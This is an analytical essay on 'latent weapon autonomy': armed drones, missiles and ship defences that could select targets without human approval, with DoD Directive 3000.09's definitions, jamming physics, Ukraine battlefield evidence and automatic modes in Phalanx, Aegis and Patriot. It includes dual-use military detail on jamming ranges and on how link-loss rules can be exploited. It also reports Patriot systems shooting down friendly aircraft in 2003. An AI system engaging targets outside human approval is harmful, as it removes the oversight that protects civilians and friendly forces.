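# Wartime Pressures to Switch On Latent Weapon Autonomy

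## What latent weapon autonomy is and how the argument runs

Latent weapon autonomy is the ability of a weapon already in service to find and attack targets without human approval, while its owner keeps that ability out of use. Many drones, missiles and ship-mounted guns carry sensors and software that do much of the work of finding a target, but a person still approves the attack. In some of them, a change of software, settings or orders could remove the need for that approval. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, largely focusing on legal and ethical questions such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who answers for its errors. Another worry is that a state may hold back from autonomy in peacetime but switch it on once a war begins or looks close, because the enemy jams its radio links, attacks come faster than people can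 judge them, or the state suspects that the enemy has already switched.

Much of the writing on the subject uses terms from the United States military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the three main ones. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class, such as all tanks of one model. An operator-supervised weapon is also autonomous, but a human can watch its engagements and stop them without having to approve each one.

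Many older articles quote the first definition with the words "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) traced the difference to the directive's 2012 version and noted that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has not changed. The definitions also don't ban anything. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The wording may change soon, because President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

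The 2023 wording defines a weapon as autonomous by what it *can* do, and as semi-autonomous by what someone *intends* it to do. Read literally, the wording puts a drone in both categories if it could find and attack targets on its own but its owner means to send it only after targets that operators have picked. The Department of Defense seems to settle such cases by intention. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need, provided nobody intends it to act autonomously in any mode. Officials must record the intended use before formal development and again before fielding. They can therefore class a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it has an autonomous capability that nobody plans to use.

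Latent autonomy is the ability to select and engage targets without human input, when it is present in a fielded weapon or could quickly be added by software but is not in use. Activation, or switching on, is the decision to use it. In the directive, "once activated" instead refers to starting or launching a single weapon, so a navy can activate a thousand missiles in that sense while people still choose every target. Having people only supervise attacks instead of approving them also activates latent autonomy, because the weapon then attacks unless somebody stops it.

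### Three ways for autonomy to be latent

In the simplest case, the weapon's software already includes an autonomous mode that someone has disabled. The best-known description of how little it might take to enable that mode comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, who both belong to a group of academics working on arms control for robots. They wrote that autonomy is essentially a matter of software, "potentially consisting of little more than a checkbox to be clicked" on a screen. An autonomous weapon might then look identical to a remotely controlled one from the outside, and an owner could show inspectors the permitted software and restore the autonomous version within minutes of their leaving. Altmann and Sauer were describing a possibility to explain why a ban would be hard to verify,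 and they did not examine a particular weapon to confirm it.

A second possibility is that the crew can switch the mode on but their orders forbid it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, contains the plainest statement that such weapons exist. According to the article, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. Anduril says the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate in teams under one operator, and has marketed them as having a human "on the loop", able to intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target. This evidence is a manufacturer's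 account of its own product. The article credits the restraint to system design as well as operating procedure, so the Altius may belong partly to the first case. Where orders are the only barrier, a new order is enough to activate the mode, without a technician or a change to the code.

In the third case, somebody still has to write the mode and load it. Altmann and Sauer thought in 2017 that converting a remotely controlled combat drone to fire whenever a simple algorithm recognised a pattern was "already doable", though they expected crude results. How long a good version would take depends on the sensors already on board, the data available to train the software, and the means of updating weapons in the field. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, Department of Defense reviewers must see that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible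 safety rule, but it also means that a tested way to load a new mode quickly is already in place.

The new software could go into the command system instead of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the decision to strike is moving into the command software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. If that is right, an upgrade at headquarters could turn a fleet of human-controlled drones into parts of an autonomous weapon system without altering the drones themselves. The third case does not include weapons that would need a new camera or processor to find a target, because they have no latent autonomy in any useful sense.

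### Three weapons against the definition

Earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries its warhead into the target, could home on a target selected by the operator. According to Just Security, a human flew the drone until the final dive, but it could keep pursuing the selected target after losing its data link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous even after the link drops, because a person has already chosen the target. Nor does homing alone amount to latent autonomy, because software that can follow a marked truck cannot necessarily find another truck.

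The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, were a step closer to autonomy. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could also identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision. A drone that can do this seems only slightly different from one that searches for targets on its own.

Older munitions raise the same difficulty. The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous so long as crews use tactics that make it likely that the missile's seeker, once it turns on, will find only targets an operator chose. If a crew fired the same missile towards an area of sea where nobody had chosen a ship, the missile would select the target, with no change to its hardware or code. Only the way people use such a weapon limits its autonomy, so it belongs to the second case.

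Altmann and Sauer point out that defensive weapons fixed on ships, trailers or the ground have long been able to identify, track and engage incoming targets on their own. Crews can set them to fire without human involvement, since an attack with missiles or mortar shells may leave no time for anyone to react. Altmann and Sauer call these weapons automatic and reserve the word autonomous for systems that operate in open, unstructured surroundings, though they admit that many weapons fall in a grey area between the two. The US directive does not make this distinction. It classes a ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor can stop it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, though the department exempts the gun from senior review if it is meant to defend against saturation attacks. The gun's autonomy is latent only when the crew keeps the automatic mode off, and everyone, including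 the enemy, expects them to turn it on under attack. So the definition of latent autonomy includes some cases that should not alarm anyone. The argument is strongest for autonomy that rivals have some reason to think will stay off.

The last example is a drone that searches an area alone. Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, detects transmitting radars and destroys them. Any enemy radar in the area is a class of target, so the Harpy was, according to Just Security, arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition decades ago. Its autonomy is in use from launch, but the same autonomy would be latent in a drone whose owner required an operator to approve each attack.

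The line between this drone and the homing one is less clear than the definitions suggest. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm that a brigade launches against a particular tank formation, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. If it does, the brigade has moved from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation, and it would be hard to identify when anyone decided to make that change.

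### What keeps the autonomy off

A peacetime limit is any rule, design choice, contract term or agreement that keeps latent autonomy switched off before a war. These limits differ mostly in who could lift them.

- National policy is a state's rule for its own forces, such as the US requirement that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, or the senior review of most autonomous weapons, a step that the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of urgent military need; a Senate committee voted in June 2026 to write both the standard and the review into law, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported.
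- Design is a limit when the weapon will not fire until an operator consents, as Anduril says of the Altius.
- A contract can bind the user of a supplier's product, and the AI company Anthropic held to such a term in early 2026 when, by Liang's account, it refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon took coercive action against it.
- Treaty proposals would bind states to one another, and Altmann and Sauer want one that prohibits the deployment and use of autonomous weapons altogether.

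Contract limits currently look the most exposed of the four in the United States. The White House has ordered national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on or prevent its use. According to Just Security, the United Nations set out in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but states had not done so, partly because they disagreed over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

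### The argument in steps

The claim that such limits may give way in war has no standard statement. The argument below is a reconstruction that joins steps from different authors, who often supply them while arguing for something else.

1. The capability is present: weapons already in service can select and engage targets alone, or could after a quick change of software.
2. War raises the value of using it.
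3. Each side fears that the other will use it first.
4. Activation is hard to see from outside.
5. So the limits that a state keeps in peacetime are weak evidence of what it will do in war.

The observations above about checkboxes and doctrine are the main support for the first premise. People with opposing policy goals support the second. CSIS, which wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, and adds that a single small strike drone in Ukraine requires three to six people. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban, expect that removing the link would also remove the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response, giving a clear advantage over a slower, remotely controlled opponent.

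The third premise required the most reconstruction. Its closest source is a remark that Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made in March 2016 and that Altmann and Sauer quote. Work said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except in things faster than human reaction, such as cyber warfare. He then conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. Work was talking about rivalry over years, whereas the premise applies his worry to the days or hours of a crisis. Altmann and Sauer do write about crises, but the advantage they describe comes from attacking first with swarms of drones, and a state could switch its weapons to autonomous operation without attacking anybody.

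The fourth premise is also theirs, but they wrote about inspectors checking compliance with a treaty. Here it concerns an adversary trying to assess the other side's forces before or during a war.

The argument concludes that compliance in peacetime is poor evidence of compliance in war, which is a weaker claim than predicting that limits will fail. Suppose one state would keep its limit throughout a war and another would drop it on the first day, but both comply in peacetime. A rival would learn almost nothing from their compliance about which state is which, and premises 2 to 4 give it reasons to plan for the worse case.

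### Where people disagree

Accounts of whether the capability already exists are inconsistent, sometimes within the same paper. CSIS states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia's V2U attack drone comes closest, but later in the same paper it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". This is probably partly because definitions of autonomy differ. By end-to-end autonomy, CSIS means a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The US definition covers only selecting and engaging targets, which the Harpy arguably did in the 1990s. The argument requires a capability between these two, good enough that a commander in trouble would want to use it.

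That makes the second premise disputable too. Just Security notes that policies against full autonomy often stem from unsolved technical problems, including unintended engagements, hacking and surprises in the environment. Altmann and Sauer themselves report that militaries have a reason to keep people in the chain, because weapons could hit their own side faster than humans can intervene. War does not remove these dangers and may worsen some. The premise holds only if war increases the benefits of autonomy more than its risks.

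The third premise requires both sides to have latent autonomy they can switch on. Altmann and Sauer expect their escalation mechanisms to have no effect against an adversary without autonomous weapons, and the fear that the other side will switch first should fade for the same reason. Even between equally capable adversaries, there is little direct evidence that governments have this fear. Work's remark is suggestive but old.

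Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons carry sealed records of the exchanges between machine and operator, which investigators could demand after a suspected violation. Such records might settle whether a weapon had acted autonomously in a past attack, but they would not help a general who needs to know during the fighting. Without them, the doubt can last for years, as it has over an attack in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described government forces there using the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, with no data connection to an operator, against retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but its manufacturer has disputed this, and Just Security still treated the question as open in 2026.

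One can also accept the first four steps and dispute the fifth. The Department of Defense requires its commanders to use weapons in line with their testing and certification and with their operators' training, and an army that has never tested a mode or trained anyone in it may gain little by switching it on in the first week of a war. Peacetime restraint of that kind does shape wartime conduct, at least for a while. The objection is strongest where the software hasn't been written and weakest where crews already know the mode but have orders not to use it.

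## Jamming and the loss of the operator link

Most remotely operated drones depend on two radio links, one that carries the operator's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. An enemy can block either link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and Russia and Ukraine have done this to each other's drones since 2022. Their war provides most of the evidence for the claim that jamming will push states to let weapons choose targets.

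Vitaliy Goncharuk argues in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (2025) that if a force can't count on a stable data link or satellite navigation, "the only option" is to give the machine enough onboard intelligence to manage alone. Goncharuk chaired Ukraine's AI Committee from 2019 to 2023 and now heads A19Lab, a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He is right that jamming is a serious problem, but a drone can cope with it in several ways, most of which leave the choice of target to a person.

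### Why the link fails near the target

In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. The receiver on a drone picks up the operator and the jammer together, so what matters is how strong the jamming is compared with the operator's signal:

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer's power / operator's power) × (operator's distance / jammer's distance)²

Both distances are measured to the drone, and the formula assumes similar antennas and a clear path from each transmitter. Suppose the jammer sits beside the target, 11 km from the operator, and transmits with the same power. When the drone has flown 1 km, the jamming is a hundredth as strong as the operator's signal. Halfway there, the two are equal. The jamming is 100 times as strong with 1 km to go, and about 12,000 times as strong with 100 metres to go. The link therefore tends to fail in the last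 part of the flight, when the operator is trying to pick out the target.

Engineers can build radios that pick a known signal out of much stronger noise, so a link can survive a ratio well above one. A radio that tolerates a ratio of 100 would keep its link until the drone was 1 km from the jammer. If the enemy used a jammer with nine times the power, the link would fail about 2.5 km out. The operator could match the increase, but a soldier hiding near the front has smaller batteries than a jammer on a truck, and a stronger signal makes him easier to find.

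Terrain usually makes things worse for the operator than the formula suggests. A drone descending towards a vehicle may drop behind trees or a hill that block the operator's signal, while a jammer next to the vehicle still has a clear path to the drone. The terrain can break the link even without a jammer.

The video link's receiver, by contrast, is with the operator. In the same example, when the drone is 1 km from the target, it is 10 km from the receiver and the jammer is 11 km away, so at equal power the jamming is slightly weaker than the video signal. A jammer near the target therefore has no distance advantage and has to rely on greater power, which it often has because small drones carry weak transmitters.

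Losing satellite navigation is a different problem from losing the operator, though people often confuse the two. Navigation satellites orbit roughly 20,000 km up, so a jammer 20 km from a drone is a thousand times closer and, at equal power, its signal is a million times stronger when it reaches the drone. Jammers can therefore disrupt satellite navigation over a much wider area than they can disrupt a control link. But a drone that loses its satellite signal may still have an operator steering it by video. Much of Goncharuk's evidence concerns navigation. He reports that Russian jamming drastically reduced the effectiveness of Western precision munitions that relied on GPS. Those weapons needed a better way to find their position, which wouldn't require letting them choose targets.

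### What a weapon can do when the link drops

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do once it stops hearing from its operator. They have five basic options.

- The weapon can return to its launch point, or to the last place where it had a signal, provided it can still navigate.
- It can wait, by hovering or circling until the link comes back, which uses up its battery and exposes it to fire.
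- It can crash, land or destroy itself.
- It can continue to a target that a person has already chosen, as the Switchblade 600 could.
- It can search for a new target and attack it.

Crashing is probably still the most common outcome when an unmanned system loses its operator link. CSIS describes most current systems as falling from the sky or drifting off course when this happens. A weapon is selecting targets autonomously only if it searches for and attacks a new target.

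These options can be combined in one flight. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that a weapon keep a changing list of actions its software may take without new human input. If the link fails or the sensors become unreliable, the weapon could lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, change position, relay data or return home. Its designers would have to specify before the mission what evidence each action requires, such as a reliable position or a confirmed target identity.

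Oktenli's main concern is how the weapon regains permission to attack. If a single good reading restores it, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Pulsed jamming can also be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. He wants the weapon to lose permission as soon as a required condition fails, and to regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, another source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. Testers would then jam the weapon and record when it lost and regained each permission.

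If a weapon is programmed to start searching for targets when its link fails, the enemy can end human control over it just by jamming the link. The enemy can also choose where this happens, perhaps beside decoys or in a crowded town. Whoever sets the rule before launch has already decided to allow the autonomy, and jamming switches it on without a commander deciding to do so during the battle.

The obvious objection to withdrawing a weapon's permission to attack when its link fails is that an enemy can then create a sanctuary by jamming constantly. The Modern War Institute article replies that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence is poor doesn't defeat the jammer and merely "converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good reason not to let a weapon fire on poor evidence, but it is less convincing when the weapon's camera still works perfectly and only the human approval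 is missing. The article seems to accept this, since it would let some classes of target remain eligible when several independent onboard sensors agree. Software that picks a target from such a class after the link has failed is selecting targets autonomously in the Pentagon's sense. The sanctuary objection therefore still has some force against any rule that always requires human approval.

### The American rule on lost communications

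United States policy once dealt with link loss directly. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers to ensure that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The May 2017 amendment made only administrative changes and kept the rule.

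Under the rule, a military service that wanted a drone to find and choose new targets after losing contact could ask senior officials to approve it as an autonomous weapon, once before formal development and again before fielding. The service could not classify such a drone as semi-autonomous.

The sentence appears nowhere in the 2023 text. Readers can easily miss the deletion because the two versions look so alike. The Arms Control Association found the overall policy unchanged but noticed significant differences on a closer reading.

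Elsewhere in the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense now states explicitly that weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes need senior review, apart from exemptions such as some defensive uses. A drone designed to search for targets after losing its link would normally need that review. The department also requires a weapon to stop an attack, or get more input from its operator, if it can't finish within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. A weapon without a link can't get more input, so it would have to stop. However, this requirement doesn't stop a drone from picking a new target while it is still within its permitted area and time.

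The 2023 text also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It explains that this means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, not "never engaging targets". This is reasonable for a general safety standard, but much less specific than the sentence it replaces.

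The change matters most for latent autonomy because the 2012 rule limited what engineers could design a semi-autonomous weapon to do after losing contact. The 2023 text relies instead on intended use, which can change faster in wartime than a design can. Commanders still need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon outside its approved category, so the deletion doesn't let a unit activate a search mode whenever it is jammed. But the deputy secretary can still grant a waiver in urgent cases. The 2012 waiver clause excluded the legal review. The 2023 clause drops that exclusion, although a separate section still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

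The White House deadline for updating the directive fell on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early October, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. That text allows autonomous weapons, subject to review, and no longer includes a specific provision on what happens when a semi-autonomous weapon loses its operator link. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

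### The record in Ukraine

Drones have become the main means of attack in this war. They carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them every month, of around 400 types. They account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). With so many drones in use, even a small improvement in their resistance to jamming would matter a lot.

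Drone losses are very large, but nobody has published a reliable count of those caused by jamming alone. In May 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They gave the figure while discussing Russian electronic warfare, but it covered losses from all causes. First-person-view drones are small drones that a pilot flies into a target using video from an onboard camera. In February 2025, Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill. Jamming was an important cause of these failures, along with technical faults and pilots' mistakes.

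Terminal guidance appears to help a great deal. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the 2026 CSIS paper, wrote in a March 2025 CSIS study that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent by removing the need for constant manual control and a stable link. These numbers are estimates, not the results of a controlled trial. Units may give guided drones to their better crews or use them against easier targets, and companies that sell guidance software have an incentive to report its successes. The baseline is also lower than the 20–40 percent that Watling and Reynolds's figures imply.

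A rough calculation shows why armies want this software anyway. The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. Press reports often put the price of a simple first-person-view drone at about $500. At a success rate of 15 percent, the middle of Bondar's lower range, each hit costs about $3,300. At 75 percent it would cost about $670, plus whatever the guidance adds. An army would break even if guidance added $2,000 to each drone, four times the drone's own price. If unguided drones succeed 30 percent of the time, a hit without guidance costs about $1,700, and the break-even price of guidance falls to $750 per drone. Neither calculation accounts for the pilots' time or the many hits that don't destroy the vehicle.

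All of this saving comes from software that follows a target a person has chosen, so it gives a commander a strong reason to buy terminal guidance but no reason to let the drone choose its own target. People who cite these hit rates to argue for full autonomy are using evidence for a more limited technology.

Evidence that either side has gone further is much thinner. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drones had, on a small scale, carried out attacks without human oversight. Saker also said the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. If its account is accurate, Ukraine was allowing autonomous attacks less than two years into the full-scale invasion. But the account came from the drone's maker, and no independent investigation seems to have confirmed it.

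The Russian case rests mainly on the V2U, the attack drone that CSIS considers closest to full autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of the drone's components and said that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercially available Nvidia computer. The service belongs to one side in the war, but it did have the hardware to examine. Components can show that a drone is able to choose a target, but not how often Russian crews let it do so or how often it chose correctly. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and says that Russia has kept improving it without the ethical and regulatory limits of the West, but gives no record of its strikes.

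There is better evidence that more limited functions have become normal. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, but judges that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy. Crews still include a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides on the attack.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has publicly committed to much of a limit on weapon autonomy. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukrainian officials have since tended to present target recognition and terminal guidance as aids for an operator who still decides whether to strike, but they are describing current practice more than promising to continue it. Russia has argued at the United Nations that existing law is sufficient and that states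 should decide for themselves what form human control takes. It voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The war doesn't seem to have changed its public position much.

The war tests whether jamming is enough to make autonomous targeting common when few formal rules restrict it. After more than four years, jamming doesn't seem to have done so. The most likely explanations are that the software isn't yet good enough for commanders to rely on, and that they have found other ways to get past the jammers. The war isn't a clean test of whether a peacetime limit survives jamming, because neither side appears to have entered it with a firm commitment to human approval.

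### Ways to keep a person in control

The most direct solution is to replace the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel through the fibre as light. Radio jamming doesn't affect it, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, even when the drone flies behind a hill. Russia began using these drones in significant numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided munitions, so it would seem not to cover a fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

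A fibre-optic drone has to carry its spool, and a longer fibre leaves less weight for explosives. Ranges of 10 to 20 km have been typical, with some longer versions. The fibre can snag on trees or break, it makes sharp manoeuvres riskier, and it may lead the enemy back to the launch site. Fibre also does not ease the shortage of pilots, which is a reason to want autonomy even without jamming. Goncharuk quotes a member of a Ukrainian drone unit who said that basic training takes at least three months.

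Another option is to bring the transmitter closer by flying a relay drone behind the attacking one. If the relay is 2 km from the attacking drone instead of 10 km, and transmits with the same power as the operator did, the jamming ratio at 1 km from the jammer falls from 100 to 4. The relay can also fly high enough to see over hills. But it needs its own link back to the operator, somebody has to launch and control it, and the enemy can shoot it down. Goncharuk points out that small interceptors now destroy other drones in the air during the war. Losing one relay could cut off every drone that depends on it.

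Engineers can also make radios much harder to jam. One method is to spread a small amount of data over a wide band of frequencies, so that a jammer has to spread its power over the same band. The advantage is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. Over a band 20 MHz wide, a command signal of 20 kilobits per second has an advantage of about 1,000, while live video at 2 megabits per second has an advantage of only about 10. Video is therefore the hardest part of the link to protect, and a pilot can't fly the last few hundred metres without it.

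An operator who only has to approve an attack needs much less data than a pilot. A drone that could fly itself to the area might send one compressed photograph and wait for a short answer, using autonomous navigation to preserve human control over targeting. The link would still have to work for a few seconds at the right moment, and the operator would have to judge from a still picture whether a truck is military and whether anyone else is nearby. A moving target might be gone before the answer arrived. Better radios cost more, and the enemy can respond with more powerful jammers.

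Drones can strike some targets without an operator link. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to the CSIS paper. Most drones of this type fly to coordinates entered before launch. Jamming can throw them off course, but a power station doesn't move, so no operator has to find it again when the drone arrives. Preset coordinates work badly against mobile targets.

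For vehicles near the front, the most important alternative is terminal guidance, but the operator has to choose the target before the link fails, at a distance given by the jamming formula. A cheap camera might lock onto a truck from 1 km away. In the earlier example with equal transmitters, a radio that tolerates a ratio of 100 also fails at 1 km, so the operator has just enough time. If the jammer has nine times the power, the link fails at about 2.5 km, and the drone must fly 1.5 km with neither an operator nor a locked target. A better camera or radio would close that gap, unless the jammer were also stronger or there were thick fog.

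A drone in this gap can turn back or fly on to where the operator last saw the truck. If it then attacks the first truck it recognises, it may well hit the right one, but nobody will have confirmed the target. Designers could reduce the risk by storing a picture of the chosen truck, restricting the search to a few hundred metres, or making the drone give up after a minute. The case for calling the drone semi-autonomous gets stronger as its search is tied more closely to the operator's choice. A crew under heavy jamming would have a reason to loosen these restrictions a little at a time, because each change would recover some drones that would otherwise be wasted.

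The pressure to switch on autonomy should be greatest far behind the front. A missile launcher on a truck 200 km away is beyond the reach of ordinary fibre-optic drones, and a chain of relays to it would have to survive over enemy territory. By the time a drone gets there, the launcher may have left the position an operator picked. Goncharuk says American planners view autonomous weapons as increasingly critical for a war in the Indo-Pacific, where ships would also move and communications might fail over much larger distances. The experience of pilots working 10 km from their targets in Ukraine is weak evidence of whether human approval would last in such a war.

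## Engagements too fast for human approval

Even with a perfect radio link, a person may not have time to approve or refuse an engagement. People who want weapons to fire without approval often cite speed, but they use the word for different problems. They may mean that the incoming weapon travels fast, that a single decision has a short deadline, or that many decisions fall due at once, which can happen even when every target is slow. The deadline for a single decision depends on how far away the crew first sees the weapon as well as on how fast it flies. A ballistic missile travelling at several kilometres per second can still give close to ten minutes' warning if satellites detect the launch 1,500 km away. A small drone flying no faster than a car leaves a soldier about four seconds if it appears over a hedge 100 metres away.

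### The time available for one decision

A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile skimming the waves at up to about 27 km. Beyond that, the curve of the earth hides it. A missile detected at that range reaches the ship in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The software needs a few seconds to establish a track and estimate what the object is, and an interceptor needs time to reach it. The time left for a person is roughly:

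time to decide = (detection distance − interception distance) / missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

Suppose tracking takes 10 seconds, the ship must hit the missile at least 3 km away, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. The crew has 65 seconds to decide with the slower missile and about 12 with the faster one. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the warning time by two-thirds but the crew's decision time by more than four-fifths, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take as long as before.

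Twelve seconds gives an alert officer time to press a button, but probably not to call another ship and ask what its radar shows.

In the same example, the crew would prefer to fire a second interceptor only after seeing that the first had missed. If judging the result takes 5 seconds, the crew facing the slower missile still has 50 seconds to decide on the first shot. Against the faster missile, the first interceptor would have to launch about 3 seconds before the radar detected the missile. Removing the human wouldn't solve this problem, so the ship would have to fire two interceptors together or detect missiles from farther away.

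### Too many decisions at once

Suppose 20 drones reach a base within 60 seconds, and an operator needs 10 seconds to look at each one and approve a shot. One operator can handle six drones in that time, so the base needs four operators. If the enemy sends 200 drones within a minute, the base needs 34 operators, and they would have to divide the targets without overlap.

An attacker can overwhelm the people approving engagements even with slow drones, by having dozens reach one city or air base at the same time. A large raid doesn't necessarily do this. Ukraine's air force counted 810 drones and decoys in one Russian raid in September 2025. If they had arrived evenly over nine hours, there would have been one every 40 seconds across the whole country, which a few people could handle.

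A defense can run out of interceptors as well as time to approve shots. A base with eight interceptors ready to fire can't stop 20 drones with them, however quickly it approves the shots. Switching to automatic fire helps only if the crew would otherwise be waiting for permission to fire working weapons.

### How crews use automatic modes

Automatic defences like those Altmann and Sauer described have existed since at least the 1980s. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as American examples.

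Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that ships use as a last resort. Its effective range is only about 1.5 km, which a missile at 300 metres per second covers in 5 seconds and one at 900 metres per second covers in less than 2. US officials told CNN that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At that distance, a crew needs to have already decided whether the gun may fire.

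Aegis links a warship's radar to its longer-range missiles. The crew can write rules in advance for which tracks the system should treat as threats, based on features such as speed, altitude and direction, and can choose whether a match triggers an alert or a launch. With automatic launch, people still exercise judgment, but mostly when they write the rules and turn the mode on.

A copy of the U.S. Army's field manual (2016) for Patriot, its main ground-based air and missile defence, lists automatic and semi-automatic modes for engagement, and automatic and manual modes for identification. A crew could apparently identify targets itself and let the system engage them automatically. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a tactical control officer who identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant who fires the missile. Automatic engagement takes a decision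 away from two people who sit side by side, with no radio link between them that an enemy could jam.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that operators were still very much in control of Patriot in semi-automatic mode, but that automatic mode was a sharp break from this. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the company had adapted the automatic mode's control logic from Safeguard, an American defence against ballistic missiles from the early 1970s.

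It is harder to establish how often crews use these modes in war. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that forces hadn't widely used them in conflicts. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft as well as missiles. According to SpaceNews, the board found that most Patriot operations were autonomous and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The two accounts may differ partly because "automated" has a different meaning in each.

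If the board was right, saturation can't be the main explanation. Iraq launched nine tactical ballistic missiles in 30 days of major combat. Each one may have left very little time to respond, but they didn't arrive in numbers that overwhelmed the crews. Once an army has bought an automatic mode and trained people to rely on it, they may use it routinely, even when they have time to think.

### The American exemption

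The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must provide local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" for an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. Its targets must be materiel, meaning equipment, though an attacking aircraft would seem to count even with a pilot inside.

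A weapon can count as "local" even if it is part of a network and sits away from the installation it protects, and the directive gives no maximum distance. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets. This one doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks. An automatic gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore enter enemy waters, still qualify as defensive, and be exempt from the senior review.

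The exemption covers only that review. The weapon still needs testing, a legal review and trained operators, but none of these requirements makes a person approve each shot.

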